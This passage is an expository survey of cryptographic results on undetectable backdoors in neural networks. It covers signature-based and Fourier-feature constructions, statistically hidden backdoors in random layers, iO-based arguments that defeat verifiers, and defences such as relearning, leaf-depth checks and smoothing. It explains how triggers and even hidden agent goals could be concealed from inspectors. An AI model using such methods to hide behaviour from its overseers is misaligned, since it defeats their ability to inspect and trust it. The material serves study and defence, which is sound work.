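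One direction has a short proof. Suppose Eve learns something from iO(C), and Bob has a different circuit C′ with the same size and function. Bob can obfuscate C′ himself to get iO(C′). No efficient algorithm can distinguish iO(C′) from iO(C), so Eve's method must work about equally well on both. Bob could therefore have learned the same thing from C′.

In the other direction, suppose an obfuscator is best-possible and C and C′ are equivalent circuits of the same size. Eve can "learn" the whole text of the obfuscated C by copying it, so by the definition some efficient method S produces an indistinguishable text from C′. The definition also applies when the original circuit is C′, so the same S produces a text from C′ that is indistinguishable from the obfuscated C′. Both obfuscations are indistinguishable from S's output on C′, and therefore from each other.

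If some version of a program hides a fact from efficient readers, then applying indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to any version of the same size also hides it. The person running the obfuscator does not need to know how the hiding version works.

### From theory to working code

Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate iO for all circuits in 2013. It and other early constructions relied on new, little-tested assumptions. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed iO for all polynomial-size circuits from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. One is that linear equations are hard to solve when some of the answers are wrong. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and a large quantum computer could break one of them. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* lists several candidates meant to resist quantum computers, including one from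 2025 that relies partly on a newly proposed problem.

Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction is efficient in the theoretical sense that the size of the obfuscated circuit is polynomial in the size of the original, but a polynomial can still be enormous. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reports that in one line of earlier constructions the output grew as s¹⁰·⁹² for a program of size s, and that researchers later reduced this to s⁵. Even at s⁵, a program of size 1,000 would have an output of size 10¹⁵, before any constant factors.

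*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one computationally heavy step from the usual way of building iO, but a decryption step still accounts for most of the computation. Suegami also works on Machina iO, a project of the Ethereum Foundation's research group PSE. PSE's *Machina iO* roadmap set obfuscation for programs with at least 64 input bits as a goal for 2026, and showed the whole plan as 10 per cent complete. The third-quarter milestone was a demonstration at that scale or, failing that, an estimate of the hardware needed. For comparison, a prompt of 1,000 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 amounts to about 15,600 bits.

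The host of the Zero Knowledge podcast described truly practical iO as "still a long ways off" in *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also describes current constructions as far from practical. So an attacker in 2026 could not use iO to hide anything in a large language model. The theoretical conclusion still holds, because a method claimed to work on every polynomial-size program must also work on obfuscated ones.

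### One input that nobody can find

iO directly protects only pairs of programs that behave identically, but it can also hide a small difference in behaviour. The argument starts with a program that needs no obfuscation. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string. For any 256-bit string y, let C_y be the program that takes a 128-bit input x, computes G(x), and opens the safe if the result equals y.

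If someone chooses y by flipping 256 coins, C_y is almost certainly safe. G has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs among the 2²⁵⁶ strings, so the chance that y is one of them is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. If someone instead picks a secret seed x* and sets y = G(x*), C_y is unsafe on input x*. An inspector who reads the code sees y, but if G is secure, no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of y apart, so the inspector cannot tell whether the program is safe.

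A cautious inspector would still notice the comparison with y and could reject the program for that reason. iO hides this comparison. Let N be a program that never opens the safe, padded to the same size as C_y.

1. When y is random, C_y and N almost certainly compute the same function, so iO(C_y) and iO(N) are indistinguishable.
2. iO(C_y) for a random y is indistinguishable from iO(C_y) for y = G(x*). If an efficient algorithm could tell these apart, anyone could distinguish the two kinds of y by building C_y, obfuscating it and running that algorithm.

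Therefore no efficient inspector can distinguish an obfuscated program that never opens the safe from an obfuscated program that opens it on input x*.

A more general argument shows that what matters is how hard the input is to find. Suppose two circuits C₀ and C₁ of the same size differ only on one input x*, and an efficient algorithm can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁). For any number t, write a circuit that behaves like C₁ on inputs below t and like C₀ on all others. If x* is below t, this circuit computes the same function as C₁, and otherwise the same function as C₀. Obfuscating it and running the algorithm on the result, several times if necessary, therefore shows on which side of t the input x* lies. Each round halves the range, so 128 rounds find a 128-bit input. It follows that if nobody who has both circuits can efficiently find x*, then nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscations apart.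 (The circuits need some padding, so that all of them have the same size.)

*A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) notes that stronger-than-usual forms of iO and one-way functions make it possible to obfuscate point functions, which return 1 on one secret input and 0 on all others. The program C in the impossibility proof is almost a point function. It is easy to protect on its own and reveals its secret only because D comes with it.

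Researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to plant backdoors in neural networks. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses iO to show that no efficient defence against backdoors works for all polynomial-size circuits.

Frequent misbehaviour gets no such protection, because random tests catch it in an obfuscated program as they would in any other.

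### What an inspector can expect

If iO and one-way functions exist, any efficient and sound verifier must reject some harmless programs, so it is incomplete. A sound verifier never approves an obfuscated C_y with y = G(x*). If it approved the obfuscated N with noticeable probability, it would distinguish the two programs, which no efficient algorithm can do. So it must almost always reject the obfuscated N, even though N never opens the safe. The difficulty comes from the obfuscation, since anyone can easily see that the plain version of N is harmless. Whoever wrote N can hand over that version, or publish the obfuscator's random choices so that others can repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. A learned program has no plain version, so an inspector has to work with the trained weights.

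No general theorem shows that inspection must fail, either. Virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible in general, so no method of rewriting programs can always keep readers from learning more than they would by running the program. Even a proof of the black-box hypothesis would not apply to much of verification, because the hypothesis concerns algorithms that decide a property for every circuit. Tools such as α,β-CROWN do not attempt that, since they may run out of time on some networks. Whether a reader succeeds therefore depends on the program, and on whether someone with the skill and a reason to hide something has rewritten it.

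## Backdoors that cannot be detected in a trained model

Few organisations can afford to train a large model, so many use one that somebody else trained. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir take the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company could build in a backdoor, so that a particular change to the last digits of the requested amount always turns a rejection into an approval, and then sell this service to applicants. Tests on random applications would almost never include an amount that triggers the backdoor. For some kinds of network, the paper proves that even an expert reading the weights could not detect the backdoor, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

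### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one, Train, takes data and returns a classifier h that answers 1 or −1. A backdoor against Train consists of two efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor takes the same data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key.
- Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns an input x′ that is close to x and gets the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

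The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell whether a classifier came from Train or from Backdoor. In symbols, every efficient algorithm A must satisfy

|Pr[A(h) = yes] − Pr[A(h̃) = yes]| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as a security parameter n grows. The parameter can be, for example, the length of a cryptographic key. White-box undetectability requires this inequality for algorithms with white-box access, and black-box undetectability only for algorithms limited to queries.

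Measuring accuracy is one efficient test, so the definition requires a backdoored classifier to be about as accurate as an honestly trained one. The inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary inputs.

The definition is also relative to Train. It requires a backdoored network to look like the output of one specified honest procedure, which may differ from how most people train networks. The significance of each result below therefore depends on which honest procedure it uses.

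Another property is non-replicability. Suppose an attacker without the key can ask for the triggered version of any inputs they choose. The backdoor is non-replicable if this attacker is barely more likely than one who has only the model to produce a new pair of close inputs with opposite answers. The definition compares two attackers because many networks misclassify some slightly altered inputs, known as adversarial examples, even without a backdoor.

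### A backdoor for any model

The most general construction uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the owner signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check a signature with the public key. No efficient forger can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

The backdoored model treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the message specifies. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The key holder can trigger the backdoor by changing only the few parts of the input that carry the signature and the specified answer.

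Someone who can only query the two models could notice a difference between them only by forging a valid signature. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable whatever the training procedure, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Even someone who reads all the code cannot efficiently find an input on which the models differ, because the code contains only the public key.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that an attacker who has seen many triggered inputs cannot create a new one without forging a signature. Any other adversarial example they find must come from a weakness of the model itself, which they could have found without seeing the triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this by noting that an attacker could replace the model's public key with their own and produce all the triggered inputs themselves.

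This construction is not white-box undetectable, because an inspector who finds a signature check inside a loan classifier has good reason to reject the classifier, even without being able to activate the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, which might look less suspicious, but they do not prove that an inspector would miss the check.

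### Hiding the secret in the random numbers

The white-box constructions concern networks whose first layer stays random. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed this approach in 2007. Training adjusts only the output layer, which makes it fast and easier to analyse. In their method, random Fourier features, neuron i in the first layer has a list of weights gᵢ, drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and a random shift bᵢ. On input x it computes

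φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The output layer takes a weighted sum of these cosines and returns its sign.

A malicious trainer can run this procedure faithfully on the client's data and change only the random numbers. The altered weights have a hidden relation to a secret list of numbers k: for every neuron, ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half-turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.1 and ⟨g, k⟩ = 3.5, the neuron's value changes from cos(2π × 0.1) ≈ 0.81 to cos(2π × 3.6) ≈ −0.81. The weighted sum therefore changes sign too, whatever output weights training has chosen, and the classification flips. The proof assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero.

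With honest weights, the values of ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ would be spread evenly between whole numbers. The altered weights instead lie in thin parallel layers called "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows k can check for these layers immediately, but an inspector without k must find the direction in which they are stacked. This is a form of the continuous learning with errors problem. In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for this problem would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the distance between the closest points. The backdoor is undetectable if at least one of two such lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers. Cryptographers already rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

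The key can be sparse, changing only about d^ε of the d inputs, where ε can be any positive constant. For a million inputs and ε = ¼, that is about 32 changes. However, this result applies to very large d. The proof bases its security on a lattice problem with as many dimensions as there are changed inputs, and computers easily solve such problems in 32 dimensions, so a concrete guarantee would need more changes.

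Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, assuming that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. Sparse PCA here means telling whether a set of random points is pure noise or varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Its hardness follows from the planted clique conjecture, the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can detect a moderately large group of mutually connected nodes that someone has added to a random network.

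In the backdoored network, the neurons' weights vary slightly more along the secret direction. Moving an input in that direction increases the spread of the numbers that reach the ReLUs. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a wider spread raises its average output. If its inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, doubling their spread doubles the average output. The key holder can therefore change the network's final answer by moving the input in the secret direction.

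Unlike the signature backdoor, the Fourier one is easy to copy. Activate adds k to the input, so anyone who sees an input and its triggered version can subtract the first from the second to get k. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

A check that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not catch these backdoors unless it also covered the random numbers. But most developers use random numbers only to set the starting weights, and then adjust every layer during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive that training.

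### Why this blocks certificates of robustness

A classifier is robust if no small change to an input alters its answer. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN prove this for one image at a time. A stronger kind of certifier would prove it for the whole classifier.

Suppose a training procedure always produced robust classifiers, and someone had a white-box undetectable backdoor for that procedure. Every input to a backdoored classifier would have a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer, so a sound certifier would never approve one. If the certifier is also efficient, it must almost always reject the honest classifiers too, even though they are robust, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart from the backdoored ones. An efficient and sound verifier must reject the obfuscated program that never opens the safe for the same reason.

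How much this rules out depends on the certifier's access to the model. If one-way functions exist, the signature construction provides a backdoor against every training procedure, so no efficient certifier limited to queries can be sound and also approve the robust classifiers that any given procedure produces. For certifiers that read the weights, the argument applies only to training procedures against which a white-box undetectable backdoor exists. In both cases, the argument covers only the approval of a model as delivered, so it does not rule out defences that change the model, such as averaging its answers over randomly altered inputs.

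### Networks that contain obfuscated code

Goldwasser and colleagues considered using indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, but concluded that its guarantee is not strong enough by itself. iO guarantees that the obfuscated versions of two equivalent programs look alike, but not that an obfuscated program looks like an ordinary trained network.

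In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and in language models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that in this work even the honest models must contain obfuscated Boolean circuits, written as parts of a neural network. An inspector therefore cannot treat obfuscated code as a sign of a backdoor, because every model contains it. Developers do not put such circuits in the networks they train, so in practice an inspector who found one would have reason to reject the model.

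Goldwasser and colleagues had raised a similar objection to earlier work by Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon, who described a model that fits its training data perfectly and gets everything else wrong, yet is indistinguishable from a model that generalises well. It is indistinguishable because it is an obfuscated program, which natural training algorithms do not produce.

### A random layer that even unlimited computers can barely tell apart

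The white-box constructions so far depend on the inspector's limited computing power. The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 changes the random numbers so little that unlimited computing power hardly helps to detect it. It also works in networks with many layers, if they meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a table A of random numbers from a normal distribution, and returns a shorter list of m numbers. Training never changes this layer.
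- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. The distortion D is the ratio of the most they can stretch a difference to the least.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

Each constraint has some precedent. Random compression roughly preserves the distances between data points, and researchers sometimes limit how much layers can stretch differences to make networks more robust. But the second constraint excludes many common designs. An ordinary ReLU erases the differences between negative numbers, so the theorem uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by a small factor such as 0.01. Layers after the first also can't compress their input, which makes it hard to include a classifier with only ten outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues instead consider networks that output an embedding,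 a list of numbers that represents the input and that another program can use for classification.

The key z is a list of n numbers, each 1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the inputs x and x + z look almost the same after the first layer, and the later layers cannot increase the difference much. The backdoor therefore gives two clearly different inputs almost the same output, whereas in the earlier backdoors a small change to the input reverses the answer. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use it to cause false matches or missed detections. The trainer could also use it honestly, by revealing z to prove who trained the network.

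A rough count shows that almost every honest network has such a list z too. For a random z, each of the m numbers in Az is typically about √n in size. The chance that a given one is smaller than this by a factor of 2^(n/m) is about 2^(−n/m), so the chance that all m are that small is about 2^(−n). There are 2^n possible lists, so about one of them should work, ignoring constant factors.

Such a z is hard to find. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the best known efficient algorithm finds a z that makes the numbers in Az only about ten times smaller than usual. For large n and m, an efficient algorithm that made them more than a few hundred times smaller could also be used to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The key holder has a z that makes them about 10³⁰ times smaller. The trainer gets this z by choosing it together with A, while everyone else has to search for one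 after A is fixed.

Choosing A and z together slightly changes the distribution of A, because tables with more suitable lists z are more likely to come up. The main step in the proof shows that the number of suitable lists varies little from one table to another. The theorem then gives two bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n). No test, however long it runs, can therefore flag backdoored networks at a rate that exceeds its rate for honest networks by more than about that amount.

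The other bound concerns the strength of the backdoor, which compares the most similar pair of outputs an efficient outsider can produce with the pairs the key holder can produce. At a strength of 1,000, the outsider's best pair is 1,000 times further apart than any of the key holder's. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × D).

For n = 10,000 and no distortion (D = 1), the bounds are:

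| Outputs of the first layer (m) | Distance √(m/n) | Strength 2^(n/m) / √(nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 | 0.03 | 3 × 10²⁹⁸ |

More compression improves both concealment and strength. With 1,000 outputs, the theorem guarantees no advantage at all, because the strength is below 1.

For m = 100, the distance is 0.1, so if half of all such networks had backdoors, the best possible test could identify the backdoored ones with 55 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The distance can never become negligible in the cryptographic sense, because m is at least 1 and so √(m/n) is at least 1/√n. To reduce it to one in a million, n would have to be 10¹² times as large as m.

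Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple test that detects a difference of this order by adding up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. With n = 10,000 and m = 100 there are a million weights, and in an honest network the sum averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,400. In a backdoored network it averages about 999,900, because the weights have almost no component in the direction of z. For a single network, the test is right only about 51 per cent of the time. But if a company planted separate backdoors in 2,000 networks, the combined sum would shift by about three standard deviations, and an inspector could tell with about 94 per cent accuracy whether the whole batch had backdoors.

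The guarantee weakens as the network gets deeper. A leaky ReLU with a negative slope of 0.01 can multiply the distortion by 100 in each layer, so for m = 100 the lower bound on the backdoor's strength falls below 1 at 14 layers, even if the weights cause no distortion. The actual backdoor may be stronger.

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Their network had 784 inputs, and its first layer had 256 outputs. A simple classifier using its embeddings was about 89 per cent accurate, compared with at most 84 per cent for linear models. In one example, an ankle boot and its backdoored version had much closer embeddings than two different pictures of ankle boots. But for a network of this size the formulas give a distance of 0.57 and a strength of about 0.02, so the theorem guarantees neither concealment nor an advantage. In a separate test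 on a single random layer, the key holder's result was 100 million to 1 billion times closer to zero than the best result from the three outsider algorithms tested. Backdoors that strong are not statistically hidden in such small layers. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss them, but they have not proved this.

### When outsiders can do better than the key holder

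Bogdanov and colleagues also found that the Fourier construction of 2022 has strength less than 1 under their definition. An efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

A rough calculation suggests why. If an input to an honest Fourier network moves by a distance r, the correlation between the old and new cosines is e^(−2π²r²). At r = ½ this is below 1 per cent, so almost every neuron's output is unrelated to its previous value. An outsider who tries a few random moves of length ½ may therefore find one that flips the classification, whereas the key k moves the input by at least 2.

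This weakens the case against certifying the robustness of these networks. An efficient attack that works on backdoored networks must work about equally often on honest ones, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish the two. The honest Fourier networks were therefore not robust at that distance, and a certifier would be right to reject them. The general argument still holds for any procedure that produces robust classifiers and can be given a white-box undetectable backdoor, but the Fourier construction is not a good example of one. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness, since nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input that activates it.

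### Classifiers that somebody has already trained

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend white-box undetectability to image classifiers with many trained layers, including vision transformers. Nobody knows the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so their honest baseline is the pre-trained weights plus random noise too small to change the classifier's answers. They prove that telling a backdoored classifier from this noisy version is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Their assumption rules out efficient tests whose advantage stays above some fixed constant as the networks grow, which is weaker than guaranteeing that every efficient test has negligible advantage. A verifier that rejected every model with added noise could still be sound, although it would also reject harmless models.

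### A malicious trainer and a special input

All of these constructions need someone to choose a secret and build the model, or its random numbers, around it, which nobody does in ordinary training. The theorems compare an honest procedure with a dishonest one, so they give no reason to expect honest training to produce a trigger to which somebody holds the key. The honest networks in the work of Bogdanov and colleagues contain pairs of inputs with almost identical outputs, but no efficient method can find them.

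Most of these backdoors make a model unusually sensitive to special inputs, while the one by Bogdanov and colleagues makes it unusually insensitive. In both cases, the hidden property is how the model behaves on inputs that almost never occur by chance, not a goal. This behaviour is relevant to a goal in the sense of a disposition, such as keeping the safe shut on every possible input. The backdoors do not show that a trainer could hide a goal that affects a model's everyday behaviour, because ordinary tests would reveal the difference.

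The signature construction comes closest to hiding a goal. A valid signature gives control to another mechanism, so a malicious trainer could in principle build an agent that starts pursuing a different aim when it receives a signed message. Someone outside the model would have to send that message, because the model contains only the public key and cannot sign anything. A model that developed a hidden goal during ordinary training would have to respond to cues that occur in the world, like the missing guardrails in Santos-Grueiro's simulation. Testers can imitate many such cues, but producing a valid signature requires the private key.

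## Defending against a backdoor without finding it

Cryptography can make it impossible to tell whether a model contains a backdoor, but the question is hard even without cryptography. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers a common kind of backdoor in image classifiers, a small patch of fixed pixel values that forces one particular answer whatever the rest of the image shows. Finding out whether a ReLU network has such a patch means searching the possible patches and checking, for each one, that no image containing it gets a different answer. Checking even one patch is a full verification problem. The paper proves that deciding whether any such patch exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is larger.

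The user of a suspect model may not need to find out whether it has a backdoor. They can instead check whether each input that arrives is a trigger, or change the model or the way it produces answers so that any backdoor stops working. Theorists have found defences of both kinds that work even when nobody can detect the backdoor.

### A game about one input

Christiano and colleagues study the question about single inputs in a paper from the 2025 conference on Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science. They consider functions that return 0 or 1 and belong to a known class F, such as all networks of a certain size. An attacker and a defender play the following game:

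1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, so f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of random inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender must say which.

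The defender gets the full description of the function, including any weights, and can draw random inputs labelled by that function. The defender never sees f and f* side by side and has no separate source of correct labels. Guessing wins half the games. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

### Why chance must pick the trigger

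An example from the paper shows that the order of the first two steps matters. Let F consist of functions that work like combination locks, each returning 1 on a single 128-bit input and 0 on every other input.

If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, it could let f be the lock that x* opens and f* be a lock with some other random combination. These two locks differ on only two inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and in both cases sees a lock with a random combination and an unrelated input that almost certainly doesn't open it. The two cases look the same, so even a defender with unlimited computing power can only guess.

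This trick fails if the attacker must choose f first. Suppose all inputs are equally likely. The trigger x* then almost never opens f, so f* must return 1 on x*, which means f* is the lock with combination x*. The defender can reject any input that opens the lock, because a random input would almost never do so.

If the attacker could pick the trigger directly, the problem would return, because the attacker could pick f's own combination. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the attacker to have a strategy that works for a random trigger. This rules out some realistic attacks, such as a dishonest supplier making a loan classifier approve one particular applicant.

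### Flexible classes are harder to defend

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible F is. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s on that set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. The locks have VC dimension 1, because no lock opens on two inputs. Classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line have VC dimension 3, because they can produce every pattern on the corners of a triangle but not on any set of four points.

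Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing power, the highest confidence a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Writing d for the VC dimension, their proof puts this confidence between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, and never below a half. If d is a million and ε is one in a billion, the best defender wins between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent of games. If ε is one in a million, the upper limit falls to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

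Rarer misbehaviour is harder for tests to find but easier to defend against, because a class with limited flexibility contains few functions that differ from f on a given input and almost nowhere else.

The upper limit comes from an attack on a shattered set, meaning a set of inputs on which F can produce every pattern of answers. The attacker takes a shattered set of a million inputs, gives all but one a probability of one in a billion, and gives the last one the remaining probability. The answers of f on the rare inputs are random. The trigger is a rare input about 0.1 per cent of the time, and the attacker then flips only that answer. The pattern is still random after the flip, so the defender can only guess, and loses half of these games, or 0.05 per cent of all games.

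The theorem doesn't cover more frequent misbehaviour, which has to be caught by ordinary testing. By the rule for random tests given earlier, confirming an error rate below one in a billion takes about three billion tests with known answers. Large networks need even more tests, because the VC dimension of a class of ReLU networks can exceed the number of weights. For d = 10¹¹, the same guarantee of 98.5 per cent would need ε = 10⁻¹⁴.

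### Relearning and voting

The defender's method is to relearn the function from its answers on other inputs. For d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹ it works as follows:

1. Draw 200 million random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. Give these examples to a learning algorithm and let it predict the answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times with fresh examples and take the majority of the predictions.
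4. Reject the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect function's own answer.

More examples would make each prediction more accurate, but would also make a batch more likely to include an input on which f* differs from f. With 200 million examples, each batch has at most a one in five chance of including such an input.

The learning algorithm, by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, has an average error of at most 0.5 per cent. If the function is clean, more than half of the predictions are therefore wrong in at most 1 per cent of games. If the function has a backdoor, the vote can fail because at least a quarter of the batches contain a corrupted example, or because at least a quarter of the predictions are wrong for ordinary reasons. The first has a probability below 0.005 per cent over 2,000 rounds, and the second happens at most 2 per cent of the time. Clean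 and backdoored functions are equally likely, so the defender loses at most about 1.5 per cent of games.

This defence is impractical because the learning algorithm takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a variant that draws just one random function from among those close to the suspect function and compares the two functions' answers on the input. Its guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but they suggest that a developer might approximate the draw by randomly perturbing the model's weights, without training from scratch.

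### What an efficient defender can do

If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the defender can use it for the relearning step. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

The converse fails, at least if programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Take a large collection of functions whose answers all look like independent coin flips. Nobody can learn such a function from examples. But any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted f* to choose, and the defender can safely accept every function.

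Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist. Their attack uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key K. The owner of K can "puncture" it at an input x*. The new key still gives the right output on every other input, but no efficient algorithm can use it to learn anything about the output on x*.

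The proof compares three programs, all obfuscated with iO:

- f contains the full key K.
- g contains the key punctured at x*, with the correct answer for x* written in separately.
- f* is the same as g, except that the answer written in for x* is the wrong one.

The programs f and g compute the same function, so iO makes them indistinguishable once they are padded to equal size. The programs g and f* differ only in the written-in answer. Someone who holds only the punctured key can't tell the correct answer from a random bit, so they can't tell it from the opposite answer. Therefore f* looks like f, even to someone who also has x*. Since x* is random and the attacker chose f without knowing x*, f paired with x* has the same distribution as f paired with any other random input. This means an efficient defender does hardly better than guessing.

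This backdoor changes the answer on only one input. If inputs have 128 bits and each circuit can be described in a million bits, the VC dimension is at most a million, and a defender with unlimited computing power would lose fewer than one game in 10³¹. The backdoor stays hidden only because the defender has limited computing time and lacks the original key K, which would let them compute the correct answer for x* and notice the change. Because the defender's knowledge matters, Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games in which the defender learns more about how the function was made.

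### Looking at how the answer was reached

For some classes, such as decision trees, defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach a given leaf that lies k different bits deep. The defence rejects any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

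Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender rejects inputs whose leaf is at least 17 questions deep. Fewer than one input in 100,000 reaches any given leaf of that depth, so across 1,000 leaves the defender rejects fewer than 1 per cent of normal inputs. Now take a trigger x* and consider the inputs that reach the same leaf as x* in both f and f*. The two trees disagree on all of them. If the two leaves are j and k questions deep, these inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of the total, so this fraction can't exceed ε. For ε just below 10⁻¹⁰, j + k must be at least 34. The trigger is random, so its leaf in f is at most 16 deep at least 99 per cent of the time. In those cases its leaf in f* is at least 18 deep, so the defender rejects it.

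This check takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. The equivalent for logical formulas would be to flag an input that gives some gate an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample. His formula differs from "the last two bits are both 1" on a single input, but he arranged its gates so that a random input produces every combination at every gate with probability at least 1/8. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the rare case, so a mechanistic defence might have to simplify a program before inspecting it.

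Christiano and colleagues leave two main questions open. The first is whether the existence of one-way functions is enough to guarantee a class of efficiently computable functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They conjecture that it is. The second is whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, which are equivalent to polynomial-size formulas, are efficiently defendable. These circuits are not efficiently learnable if a certain cryptographic problem is hard. Neither question appears to have a published answer.

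### Drowning out the trigger

Other defences try to make the model harmless without judging any input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* analyses one based on randomised smoothing, in which the user runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. If the trigger moves an input only a short distance compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the original and triggered inputs have almost the same distribution, so the averages are almost the same too. For example, if the noise in each coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation 10, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 1 can change the average of a yes-or-no answer by at most about 4 percentage points.

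The user must know a limit on how far the trigger moves the input. With the same noise, a trigger that moves it by 20 could change the average by as much as 68 points, so an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a larger trigger. More noise would help against a larger trigger, but it would also blur the model's answers on normal inputs. In the Fourier networks described earlier, random moves much shorter than the key scramble almost every neuron's output, so enough noise to hide the key would also destroy nearly everything the network has learned.

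A user could also train the model a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. This doesn't work in general, since the paper shows how to build signature backdoors that survive further training by gradient descent. Alternatively, the user could require the supplier to prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed training procedure. The user could supply the random numbers to prevent tampering, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and the proof doesn't help a user who relies on the supplier's expertise to choose the procedure.

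### Repair without detection

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out another weakness of smoothing. An attacker who cares about one particular input can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood around it. Almost no random input falls in such a neighbourhood, so the model's measured accuracy barely changes, but every noisy copy of the input gets a corrupted answer. They look instead for methods that query the model far from the input. They borrow Or Zamir's analogy of hand-washing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

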